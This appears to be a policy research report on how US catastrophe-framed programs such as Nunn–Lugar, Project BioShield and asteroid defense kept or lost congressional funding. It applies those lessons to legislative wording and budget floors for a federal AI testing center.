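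The House committee's 2027 bill provides at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. The AI center has no such minimum. The same bill includes $20 million for a spacecraft to visit Apophis, an asteroid that will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029. The administration had tried to cancel that mission a year earlier. The Senate subcommittee's proposal gives NASA science $7.43 billion, according to Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026). The House would provide $6 billion, so the Senate's version leaves much more room for asteroid work.

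The telescope is still in development, and NASA (2026) reported in October that the sunshade, its largest component, was nearly in its final form. The program's support may be harder to keep after launch. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) shows planned funding for asteroid defense falling from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, as spending on NEO Surveyor drops. A lower budget makes sense once the telescope is built, but the program will then have no large spacecraft under construction to attract local sponsors. The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* describes the program's hold on its funding as "tenuous".

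### Nunn–Lugar and the defense budget

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread across several new countries, and American officials feared that nobody would keep control of them all. Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, proposed that the United States pay to transport, store and dismantle them safely. The Senate approved the proposal 86 to 8 that November.

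The justification for the Nunn-Lugar program, officially called Cooperative Threat Reduction, combined catastrophe and security framing, since a stolen warhead could kill a city's population and the likely victims included Americans. Congress funded the program with Defense Department money instead of foreign aid. It provided $300 million to $400 million a year between fiscal 1992 and 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*.

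Because Nunn-Lugar was funded from the defense budget, supporters could compare it with other military spending. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* points out that seven years of the program cost less than one year of research and development on missile defense. Destroying a missile in its silo is a cheap way to stop it, so even a senator who cared only about American military strength could vote for the program. But opponents could point out that every dollar that went to Russia was one the Pentagon couldn't spend on its own forces.

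### What Congress cut after 1994

The program's hardest budget fight came in 1995, after Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the November 1994 elections. President Clinton requested $371 million for fiscal 1996. The House proposed $200 million and the Senate $325 million, and they settled on $300 million. U.S. Congress' *Conference Report on the FY96 Department of Defense Appropriations Act* (1995) breaks down the amounts, in millions of dollars.

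| Part of the program | Request | Final | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms reduction | 167.5 | 167.5 | 167.5 | 167.5 |
| Chemical weapons destruction | 104 | 79 | 0 | 104 |
| Defense Enterprise Fund | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fissile material | 29 | 29 | 6 | 29 |
| Other | 30.5 | 24.5 | 26.5 | 24.5 |
| Total | 371 | 300 | 200 | 325 |

The Defense Enterprise Fund invested in defense conversion, helping former Soviet weapons businesses make civilian products. Both chambers gave it no new money, but negotiators let it use up to $2 million of older funds to manage its existing investments. They also banned the program from paying to house current or former Soviet officers.

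Congress cut nothing from nuclear arms reduction or from the work on fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. For nuclear weapons, it more or less protected the program's main work and cut what had been added to it. But it also cut $25 million, about a quarter of the request, from chemical weapons destruction, and destroying nerve gas was surely part of the program's main purpose.

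The House had also tried to cut much more than add-ons. Of the $171 million it wanted to cut, $127 million would have come from chemical weapons and fissile material work, and only $40 million from the enterprise fund. The Senate blocked most of these cuts. If the House had prevailed, Nunn–Lugar would have lost most of its non-nuclear work despite its plainly stated purpose.

The conditions attached to the money threatened the program at least as much as the cuts did. The House wanted to freeze all the money until the president certified that Russia had ended its offensive biological weapons program. If he couldn't, the United States would have stopped dismantling nuclear missiles because of a dispute over biological weapons. U.S. Congress' *Conference Report on the FY96 National Defense Authorization Act* (1996) describes an agreement that held back only $60 million of Russia's money over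 that issue. If the president couldn't certify Russia's compliance, he could spend the $60 million on eliminating strategic weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan or Belarus instead. But negotiators also suggested that Russia could lose its eligibility if it broke limits on conventional forces such as tanks, which had little to do with the program.

The add-ons could support the main goal. An officer who would lose his home when his missile base closed had a good reason to keep it open, so providing housing could speed up dismantlement. Gina Raimondo made a similar argument for child care at chip factories. But this connection takes longer to explain than the complaint that American taxpayers are buying houses for Soviet officers.

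Critics used the add-ons to argue that the program had moved away from its original purpose. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* accepted that the program initially responded to a pressing danger, but complained that defense conversion and officer housing did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. AI safety advocates make the same complaint about dilution, but Cato, a libertarian think tank, considered the whole program wasteful.

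Congress restricted the program again in 1996. According to the U.S. Congress' record of a House debate that year, a member explained that money for fiscal 1997 would go only to "core" dismantlement, such as destroying bombers, missiles and silos. The bill barred spending on housing, environmental restoration, job retraining and peacekeeping with Russia, including with unspent money from earlier years. The member said such activities had been "at the heart of the controversy."

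That June, the Senate considered an amendment by the program's sponsors, Nunn and Lugar, to authorize money for additional security measures, according to the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997* (1996). The program was probably harder for the House to kill because a well-known senator from each party treated it as his own.

It isn't clear whether the add-ons helped the nuclear work survive. They may have protected it, since the enterprise fund absorbed $40 million of a $71 million cut that might otherwise have fallen on silos and missiles. But they may also have caused the cut by giving critics something to ridicule. One year's budget fits both explanations. The records do show that Congress could remove unpopular activities without ending the program, and that neither chamber's final bill protected the enterprise fund.

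Nunn–Lugar still exists but is much smaller. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* gives it $221.3 million to reduce chemical, biological and nuclear threats. That would be $61.5 million (about 22%) less than in 2026, based on the comparison in the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Defense Bill Summary*. Prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so the House amount would buy only a little over a third of what $300 million bought then.

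Some decline is natural for a program that has already destroyed many of the weapons it was meant to destroy. But a lack of room in the defense budget can't explain why the program shrank, because it was easy to afford. The Senate's bill has nearly $1.1 trillion for defense and intelligence, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, and $221.3 million would be about one dollar in every 5,000 of that.

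### Ten years of money for Project BioShield

Project BioShield began after the 2001 anthrax mailings to American journalists and senators. When President George W. Bush signed the law in July 2004, he said it would help the country buy and develop defenses against "catastrophic attack", according to Kadlec's *Renewing the Project BioShield Act*.

The program had to give companies a reason to develop drugs that only the government would buy. Suppose a company could develop a smallpox treatment in eight years for $300 million. Hospitals wouldn't buy it, because nobody has smallpox. Under ordinary appropriations, the company would have to bet that Congress would still want the drug after several elections. If it doubted that, it would work on something else, and the drug wouldn't exist when an attack came.

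Congress therefore used an advance appropriation, which provides money now for an agency to use in later years and is much stronger than an authorization. It set aside $5.593 billion for fiscal 2004 through 2013, an average of about $559 million a year, to buy countermeasures against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies could see that the money was already in law.

It still wasn't a guarantee, because one Congress can't stop the next from changing the law. Later Congresses canceled some of the money in the account and transferred some to other programs. By fiscal 2011 they had removed $1.461 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*. The service's later report, *The Project BioShield Act*, puts the total at $2.078 billion, and by 2014 it had reached $2.291 billion, or 41% of the original sum.

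The unspent balance was probably an attractive target because an appropriator who needed money for something urgent could take it without canceling a contract or firing anyone. By the time of the 2011 report, the government had committed about $2.5 billion to countermeasures against anthrax, botulism, radiation and smallpox. After the removals, roughly $1.6 billion remained in the account with only a couple of years to go.

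The transferred 41% was not all dilution. Some of it went to further developing the same kinds of countermeasures, which could give BioShield more products to buy, and some went to preparing for pandemic influenza, which could also kill a great many people. The rest of the $5.593 billion, about $3.3 billion, closely matches the $3.309 billion the government had committed by 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. So at least 59% of the advance appropriation went to its stated purpose, and more if advanced development counts.

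The approach might suit an AI testing center better than it suited BioShield because the center could spend its money steadily. BioShield had to wait for companies to develop products, so its money could sit unused for years. If Congress gave the center $270 million for ten years and it spent $27 million a year on staff and computers, its balance would shrink predictably, though a later Congress could still take money from the large balance in the early years.

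When the ten years ended, BioShield survived, but its money now had to come through annual appropriations. U.S. Congress (2013) included the program in a broader law renewing the country's preparedness programs and authorized up to $2.8 billion for it over the next five years. For fiscal 2014, Congress provided $255 million, less than half the annual average in the original plan and about a quarter less than the annual average left after the removals.

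The budget later recovered and was $820 million by fiscal 2023, so the program didn't need advance money to keep existing. The drug companies may have needed it more, since they can't predict from even a generous annual budget what Congress will pay for in eight years.

BioShield now depends on the annual bill for health, labor and education, where it competes with medical research, schools and addiction treatment. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* recommends about $210 billion in base discretionary funding for that bill in 2027. Congress hasn't finished the bill, and final 2027 spending decisions are expected to wait for the new Congress, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026). Under the original arrangement, the money to buy a smallpox drug was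 already available, so a company developing one could have ignored the delay.

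## Which catastrophe-focused programs lost funding, and why?

In September 2021, when Covid-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the Biden White House proposed a program against pandemics that would have been far bigger than Project BioShield. Congress never passed the first installment, even though it's hard to think of a better time to ask for money to prevent a catastrophe.

### The $65 billion pandemic plan

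The White House's pandemic preparedness plan would have cost $65.3 billion over about a decade, according to Science's *White House releases $65 billion pandemic preparedness proposal*. Its main aim was to develop, test and produce vaccines much faster. It also included a "mission control", modeled on the Apollo program, to coordinate the many agencies. *White House releases new plan to better respond to future pandemics* (Fossum and Fox, 2021) reported that Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, warned that a pandemic worse than Covid-19 could come within ten years.

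The White House also made an economic argument, writing in *Biden Administration to Transform Capabilities for Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) that it was "hard to imagine a higher return on national investment". As an invented example, suppose a severe pandemic would cost the country $10 trillion and has a 2% chance of starting in any year. The expected loss is then $200 billion a year, and a plan costing $6.5 billion a year pays for itself if it prevents a little over 3% of that loss. But appropriators have to find the $6.5 billion this year, and the disaster it prevents might not have happened until long after they retired.

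The White House hoped to get the first $15 billion through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. In July 2021, some Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, had asked for at least $30 billion, according to NY1 (2021).

Reconciliation removed the need for Republican votes, but Democrats held only 50 Senate seats, so any one Democratic senator could block the bill. The pandemic money also had to compete with child care, clean energy and health insurance. The bill stalled in December 2021, and the Inflation Reduction Act, the smaller law Congress passed in August 2022, did not include the pandemic fund. It also left out monthly payments to parents, which had millions of beneficiaries, so the fund's omission isn't evidence that anyone objected to catastrophe framing.

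### How the preparedness law lapsed

The fight over renewing the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 is better evidence of political resistance, because renewal would have required far less than $65 billion. The act authorized many of the government's programs for health emergencies. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, but many of its provisions expired in September 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025).

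In July 2023, committees in both chambers approved versions of the renewal, according to *Senate HELP and House Energy and Commerce pass PAHPA reauthorizations* by NACo, which represents county governments. But the Senate's bill also dealt with drug prices and drug shortages, and Axios (2024) reported that disagreement over shortages was one reason a deal looked unlikely.

Vaccines were another problem for the renewal. Chip Roy, a member of the conservative House Freedom Caucus, worried about the "empowerment of the federal government in engagement and push of vaccines" (Axios, *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics*, 2023). House Republicans and Democrats ended up with separate proposals. A bipartisan health package that included the renewal fell apart in late 2024 (Reiling, *Twenty years of PAHPA modernization through reauthorization*, 2026).

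Covid-19 made the preparedness law harder to renew, even though few events could have drawn more attention to pandemics. It convinced people that pandemics are dangerous, but it also left many of them angry about how governments responded. An AI incident could likewise hurt the cause of AI safety advocates who expect it to help. If officials responded to an AI-run cyberattack by shutting down popular services for a month, some legislators might remember the shutdown better than the attack.

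On 24 November 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced a new House bill to renew PAHPA. They kept the initials but replaced "Pandemic and All-Hazards" with "Protecting Americans from All-Hazards". In *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), Trahan talks about measles and flu, while Dunn mentions new strains of Ebola, a suspected plague incident in Russia, and Iran's nuclear ambitions. Trahan founded a Pandemic Preparedness Caucus in 2020, so she presumably doesn't object to the word "pandemic" herself. The sponsors may have dropped it because it reminds some Republicans of vaccine mandates. They will probably have to introduce the bill again in January.

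### What Congress pays for preparedness now

The lapse did little damage to the budget. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which runs BioShield and several related programs, received $3.63 billion in fiscal 2025 and $3.69 billion in fiscal 2026, according to its operating plan (ASPR, 2026). Appropriators kept funding the programs and used temporary extensions to keep parts of the old law in force, but Congress refused the expansion.

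The White House wants to cut ASPR's budget in 2027. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* gives these figures, in millions of dollars.

| Budget line | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which develops drugs and vaccines | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 |
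| Health care readiness, mostly hospitals | 307 | 30 |
| "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" | 10 | 327 |
| Whole agency, including lines not shown | 3,693 | 3,337 |

About $105 million of BARDA's cut is salaries that ASPR would pay from a different line, so the real cut is nearer $291 million.

The line called "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" would grow more than thirtyfold, but the increase is apparently for making medicines in the United States, including antibiotics, intravenous fluids and the key ingredients of everyday drugs. Some of this would help in a pandemic, when foreign suppliers might stop shipping. ASPR also hopes to bring back "high-quality manufacturing jobs". Dilution can evidently happen under a catastrophe label too, if the label is already in the budget and officials want to pay for something else.

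The White House wants to abolish $240 million in hospital preparedness grants, which is some evidence against the argument for broad labels. The grants help with hurricanes and bus crashes as well as pandemics, and they reach hospitals across the country. The White House also wants to abolish the Medical Reserve Corps, which has more than 260,000 volunteers in about 717 units.

House appropriators mostly agreed on hospital preparedness but not on medical countermeasures. Their bill cuts hospital preparedness by $237 million and increases funding for BioShield and the stockpile, leaving ASPR with $44 million less overall, according to R&D World. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Bill* describes a $105 million increase for drugs, vaccines and other medical countermeasures as "strengthening America's biodefense". The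 committee approved the bill along party lines on 9 June, according to NACCHO's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026).

Here the same committee favored the narrow programs with a security purpose over the broad one, at the same agency and in the same year. The label might have had nothing to do with the choice, since Republicans may think that states and hospitals should pay for their own readiness. The cut also isn't final. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill only on 16 November.

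In July 2026, federal health agencies estimated that preparing for pandemics and other health emergencies would cost $53.5 billion over three years, compared with $20 billion if funding stayed flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The difference is about $11 billion a year, more than Biden's plan would have cost. ASPR described the estimate as its professional judgment, a term that lets an agency disagree with a budget request without saying so directly. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations criticized the estimate for lacking a cohesive plan, and thought that competing interests among the agencies would make it hard to set priorities if Congress provided less.

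One small program is an especially close match for the AI center. In both 2025 and 2026, BARDA had $10 million for drugs and vaccines against "Disease X", a still-unidentified pathogen that could cause the next pandemic. The US center was allowed exactly the same amount. So Congress will spend a little on a hypothetical catastrophe with an ominous name. But BARDA and its partners estimate that they need $775 million to develop countermeasures for emerging diseases. Reiling points out that most of the money for that work has come from emergency bills passed after outbreaks such as Ebola, Zika and Covid-19.

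### A law about human extinction

Congress has also passed a law about catastrophe in general, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Senators Rob Portman (R-Ohio) and Gary Peters (D-Michigan) introduced in June 2022. It concerned risks that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The report mentions human extinction and lists AI as a possible emerging risk, though only because people might abuse it. It does not mention AI escaping human control.

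The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 3 August 2022, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Josh Hawley, who later addressed loss of control in his own AI bill, was present, as was Rick Scott, who stressed competition with China at the September 2026 hearing. Senators did not have to record their votes, but none seems to have found the subject too strange to let the bill pass.

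The standalone bill died in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). But the Congressional Record (2022) shows that by October its text was part of a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill, and Congress passed a revised version inside that bill in December. ExecutiveGov reports that the defense bill also had provisions on cybersecurity and mental health support for disaster survivors. Weingast's model would predict this kind of bundling.

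The committee's version required the president to set up an interagency group that included the heads of NASA, the National Science Foundation and NIST. The group would assess the risks within a year and again every ten years. The government would also have to plan how to meet Americans' basic needs after a catastrophe and test the plan in a national exercise. The final law put the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge instead of the president.

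A federal law that mentioned extinction led to the assessment, which RAND, a research organization, wrote for the Department of Homeland Security and published in October 2024. The assessment covered asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and AI.

However, a study costs much less than a program. The committee's bill authorized no money, and the Congressional Budget Office didn't estimate what the work would cost agencies. The bill gave existing officials more duties without creating an office or a fund that appropriators could later support or refuse. The bill is good evidence that senators will accept catastrophe framing when it requires almost no spending, but it doesn't show whether they would have funded a program to reduce the risks.

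### The electromagnetic pulse commission

A nuclear weapon detonated high in the atmosphere would produce an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power grids over a very wide area. On 30 October 2000, Congress created a commission to study the threat, according to *EMP Commission Reports, Testimony and Articles* (Mabee, 2017).

The commission's members openly framed the threat as catastrophic. In 2008 the chairman, William Graham, told a House committee that an attack could leave only about 30 million Americans, roughly one in ten, alive in a "basically rural economy". The Washington Examiner's *New worries about apocalyptic EMP attacks give congressional committee fresh life* (2017) describes the commission as having issued apocalyptic warnings since 2001.

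Congress re-established the commission in the annual defense bill on 25 November 2015 and, unusually, appropriated money for it within a month, on 18 December. But the commission didn't meet until January 2017, more than 13 months into a 19-month mandate that ended that June. The EMP Commission's *Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018) blames the delay on the Defense Department, which was slow to provide the money, security clearances and contractors.

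This is the commission's account. Security clearances are slow for everybody, so the delay could have been ordinary bureaucracy. Either way, Congress had done what the commission's supporters wanted, and the host agency still used up most of the time. The US AI center could have a similar problem even if Congress gave it the full $27 million.

Accounts of the commission's closure differ. Mabee and an opinion article in The Hill, *North Korea won the battle against America's EMP Commission*, both date it to 30 September 2017, the last day of the fiscal year, so the office may have stayed open for a few months after its mandate ran out. North Korea was testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles at the time. On 12 October, Graham and Pry (2017) told a House subcommittee in *North Korea Nuclear EMP Attack* that such an attack was "An Existential Threat". By late November, according to the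 Washington Examiner, Congress had moved to revive the commission.

The commissioners were unpaid, so closing the commission can't have saved much money. It was also a temporary body whose job was to write reports, and it had done so. Its closure after 17 years is therefore a weaker example of failure than the closure of a laboratory with its work half done.

### Six cases compared

The table sets these three cases beside the programs that lasted. The scores involve some judgment, especially on partisanship.

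| | Asteroid defense | Nunn–Lugar | BioShield | 2021 pandemic plan | Catastrophic risk act | EMP commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Lasted and grew | Lasted but shrank | Lasted | Congress refused the first $15 billion | Became law, produced a study | Closed in 2017, then a move to revive it |
| Size of request | $4 million to about $350 million a year | $300 million to $400 million a year at first | About $559 million a year at first | About $6.5 billion a year | None in the committee's bill | Small |
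| Host agency | NASA | Defense | Health | Several | Homeland Security | Defense |
| Measurable target | Yes, 90% of asteroids | Yes, weapons destroyed | Partly, drugs bought | Partly, faster vaccines | No, only reports | No, only reports |
| Recent focusing event | Not when growth began | Yes, Soviet breakup | Yes, anthrax mailings | Yes, Covid-19 | Yes, Covid-19 | Not in 2000 or 2015 |
| Contractors or districts that benefit | Yes, since DART | Weak, work was abroad | Yes | Yes | No | Hardly any |
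| Funding period | One year | One year | Ten years, then one | About a decade | None | Temporary |
| Tied to one party | No | Somewhat | No | Yes | No | Unclear |

Having a measurable target comes closest to distinguishing the programs that lasted from the other three. Neither the catastrophic risk act nor the EMP commission had one, and a finished report is no reason to provide more money the next year. But a target isn't enough to secure more funding, because NASA had one for five years before its search budget grew. Having a target may also just reflect the kind of work a program does, since programs that build or destroy things can usually count them.

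Whether a program benefits particular companies or districts is a less reliable guide to whether it keeps its funding. Such beneficiaries helped asteroid defense and BioShield, but Nunn–Lugar lasted with few of them. The pandemic plan would have paid many drug companies and laboratories, but it still failed.

Which agency hosted a program explains very little about whether it lost funding. The Defense Department ran Nunn–Lugar for decades but failed to convene the EMP commission's first meeting within a year. Support from someone powerful who watched over the work, as Nunn and Lugar did, probably mattered more.

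Neither a recent focusing event nor advance funding distinguishes the programs that lasted from those that didn't. Congress refused the plan that followed the largest focusing event in the table, while the asteroid budget began to grow even though no asteroid had hit anyone. BioShield survived the move from advance funding to annual appropriations, and the other two lasting programs had only ever had annual appropriations.

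The pandemic plan is the only case clearly tied to one party, so it might have lost funding because of partisanship. But it was also by far the most expensive, and we can't tell from a single case which mattered more.

These comparisons are fragile. If a coin toss decided whether each program met a condition, that condition would still perfectly separate the three programs that survived from the three that didn't one time in 32. With seven independent conditions, the chance that at least one would do so is about 20%. The real conditions are not independent, and someone else would score several of them differently.

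A bigger limitation is that all six programs in the table were openly about a catastrophe, so comparing them may suggest what helps such a program survive but can't measure the effect of catastrophe framing. A fair test would need pairs of programs that did similar work at a similar cost under different labels. The hospital grants and BioShield come closest, but they also differ in what they pay for.

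### Was it just the cost?

A skeptic could argue that Congress decided which programs to fund based on their cost, and that framing had no effect. The pandemic plan cost more than ten times as much per year as BioShield.

This probably explains most of what happened to the pandemic plan. Legislators kept funding BioShield, the stockpile and Disease X, so they were willing to pay for smaller programs justified by the threat of a future pandemic. They could have afforded the plan too, since $6.5 billion is only about 3% of the base funding that the Senate Appropriations Committee recommends for health, labor and education in 2027. But funding it would mean taking that much money from people who would notice the loss.

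Cost does not explain the other cases well. The EMP commission cost almost nothing and still lost most of its second term. Renewing the preparedness law would have kept existing programs on a firmer legal footing but would not have funded them, and the renewal still stalled over vaccines and drug shortages. House appropriators raised BioShield's funding above $850 million while cutting a hospital program less than a third its size.

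Cost and framing may also interact. Most members never notice a $10 million item, but a $65 billion request attracts news coverage and opponents who will examine every word. Catastrophe framing might therefore be safe for a small program but risky for a large one, although a large program is also harder to justify without it.

On this view, the AI center still costs little enough to be safe. The White House wants $27 million for it, about 1/240 of what the pandemic plan would have cost each year. Even the $100 million a year that Representative Obernolte has in mind is less than the increase House appropriators proposed for medical countermeasures. A cautious appropriator could refuse either sum because he dislikes the center or the warnings about AI, but he would have trouble arguing that the country can't afford it.

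## Can a broadly named program have a narrow purpose in law?

A legislator who dislikes warnings about AI may never read past a program's title. Advocates could therefore give a program a bland title and put its narrow purpose in the operative text, which tells an agency what it must do and how it may spend its money. In 2022 Congress passed a law about risks to human civilization inside a defense bill, so unusual aims can become law this way. If this also worked for AI testing, advocates could win the votes that a broad label attracts without diluting the program's purpose as much.

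### What the bills would have the center do

In 2024, House and Senate committees approved bills to write the US center into law. The Senate bill would have kept the name AI Safety Institute, and the House bill would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Four newer proposals appeared between February and June 2026. The senators who sponsored the 2024 bill, two from each party, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as a discussion draft. Obernolte then introduced a much smaller bill, the *AI Security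 and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with Democratic support.

| Bill | Tasks listed for the center | Cyber and biological threats | Loss of control | Money authorized for the center | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | 17 | Named | Not named | No sum | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, 26 February |
| American Leadership in AI Act | 5, all optional | Not named | Not named | $10 million for 2027 | Bill text dated 21 April |
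| Great American AI Act | 27 | Named | Named | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | Discussion draft, June |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | 7, before amendments | Named | Not named | $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0, 25 June |

The Great American draft is the clearest case of a bland title with a catastrophe inside. The center would keep the name "Standards and Innovation", and its founding purposes would be American leadership, faster adoption, security and sharing information with companies. But the draft also defines "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways:

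- helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The center would license independent auditors to check whether companies keep this risk at an acceptable level. The draft defines the level as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. The legal definition of "interpretability" even includes finding the causes of a model's deceptive behavior.

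But supervising the auditors is only one of the center's 27 duties. The center would also list occupations that need AI training, study how the government could use AI against fraud, and develop ways to label AI-made content. All 17 functions in the Senate bill reappear in the draft, some almost word for word, so Obernolte and Trahan seem to have combined the Senate's list with their own. The bigger budget could make up for the wide range of duties. If a fifth of the $100 million went to work on catastrophic risk, that would be $20 million, as much as Obernolte's smaller bill would authorize for the whole center.

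The Senate bill's strongest language about dangerous AI applies to a testing program, separate from the center, that NIST and the Energy Department would run together. The program would have to give priority to security vulnerabilities, including AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own, and consider whether models trained on biological data could help create a pandemic. But under the bill, the program would be judged by how well it encouraged partnerships and how it affected the use of AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that a manager might then spend her time arranging partnerships, because she could score well without finding any dangerous capabilities.

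Obernolte's smaller bill has the most focused list of duties. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version of the bill it adopted as its starting point, would have the center test AI systems, look for security flaws, reduce misuse and compare American models with foreign ones. Companies could volunteer their models for tests of risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. The duties don't mention loss of control, or even safety.

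The House Science Committee then moved the bill slightly closer to safety researchers' concerns. According to its *Full Committee Markup*, members added standards for AI agents, research on interpretability, and an assessment of trends in autonomous AI research and development. George Whitesides, who later helped found the AI safety caucus, proposed the assessment. AI systems that do AI research are central to the fear of recursive self-improvement, but the Republican-led committee adopted his amendment by voice vote, a month before the July break-ins became public.

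The committee also approved nine other bills that day, including ones on detecting AI-made content, training people to build trustworthy AI, and measuring data centers' energy and water use. A member who cared about deepfakes could therefore get a deepfake bill without giving the center another task. This seems a better way to build a coalition than adding everyone's cause to one program, although several of the bills would give work to NIST, which might have to pay for it all from the same research account.

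### What the agency could still decide

Small differences in a bill's wording can matter more than the number of activities it lists. Under Lieu's bill, the center's activities "may include" testing what AI systems can do, so a director could leave out such testing. Obernolte's bill mostly uses "shall", but it leaves the center to define important terms.

Most of the testing in Obernolte's bill applies to "covered" AI systems, a term the center would have 180 days to define. The definition would have to identify the characteristics and capabilities of systems with implications for national or economic security. The director would consult the White House science office and intelligence and cybersecurity officials, and could update the definition.

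If a director decides that a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers has implications for national security, the center could test for it, because cyberattacks and weapons are only examples of the risks it may examine. The next director could remove self-copying from the definition, and the tests could legally stop.

Publishing evaluations would also be optional under the bill (the director "may" release them), and information from a company would stay secret unless the company agreed to release it. The center has already stopped publishing its research, so the bill would not restore outsiders' ability to judge its work. Congress would at least get a yearly report with the center's budget, goals and measures of performance.

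A narrower clause, invented here as an example, might read: "Each year the Director shall test whether the five most capable American AI models can evade human control, and shall publish a summary of the results." It specifies how many models to test, sets a yearly deadline and requires a public summary, so a subcommittee could tell whether the center had complied. But it could become outdated if, in five years, the most dangerous models are foreign or the important tests involve thousands of agents working together. A precise legal target also doesn't guarantee funding. NASA had one for its asteroid search for years before it had the money to pursue it.

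### Floors and ceilings

Spending laws offer other ways to protect a purpose. Under the fiscal 2026 wording quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST had to spend "no less than" $55 million on its AI research as a whole and could spend only "up to" $10 million on the center.

| NIST's spending on AI (invented) | Amount for the center | Does it follow the wording? |
|---|---|---|
| $55 million | $10 million | Yes |
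| $55 million | $0 | Yes |
| $80 million | $10 million | Yes |
| $50 million | $10 million | No, it is below the floor |
| $60 million | $15 million | No, it is above the ceiling |

The center could receive at most $10 million of the $55 million, so the wording guaranteed at least $45 million for NIST's other AI work. The negotiators also said the center's money was for advancing "AI research, standards, and testing", so the center could have spent it all on standards. If the wording had been "no less than" instead of "up to", NIST would have had to spend at least $10 million on the center and could have spent more.

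A floor can also be a percentage. The same agreement directed NIST to pass at least 85% of the money for a manufacturing program directly to the program's local centers. For an AI program, a percentage would protect the share spent on catastrophic risks. If Congress required the US center to spend 60% of its money on severe risks, that would be $6 million of a $10 million budget and $16.2 million of a $27 million one. The center would also need a floor in dollars, because a percentage doesn't guarantee that it gets any money, and someone would have to define "severe".

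Where the words appear also matters. The center's amount appears only in the negotiators' explanatory statement, but the manufacturing program has its own $175 million line in the act itself (Congressional Record, *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations*, 2026).

NIST's earmarks are even better protected. The act sets aside $405,331,366 for the projects listed in a table in the explanatory statement and forbids NIST to spend the money on anything else. A university with an earmark for laboratory equipment therefore has a stronger legal claim on NIST's budget than the federal government's own AI testing center does.

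Congress required the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the weather service, to spend most of its budget according to tables in the explanatory statement. It could protect the center with a similar clause for NIST. The center's funding amount and purpose could then stay in a table that few people read and still bind the agency. This may be the most practical way to combine a broad label with a narrow purpose, since the few appropriators who would have to agree already know what the center does.

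Ordinary report language still has some force, however. Federal Budget IQ describes rules that bar agencies from cutting or redirecting money for listed programs without the appropriations committees' approval. Agencies also had to send the committees spending plans within 45 days of the law's enactment. President Trump signed it on 23 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026), so the plans were due by early March. But it is hard to say what would count as cutting a program whose funding has a maximum but no minimum.

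A separate line in the act would make the center's money easier to track and harder to divert, but it would also make the center easier to find for anyone who wanted to abolish it. As long as the center is popular with the committees, the protection is probably worth the added visibility.

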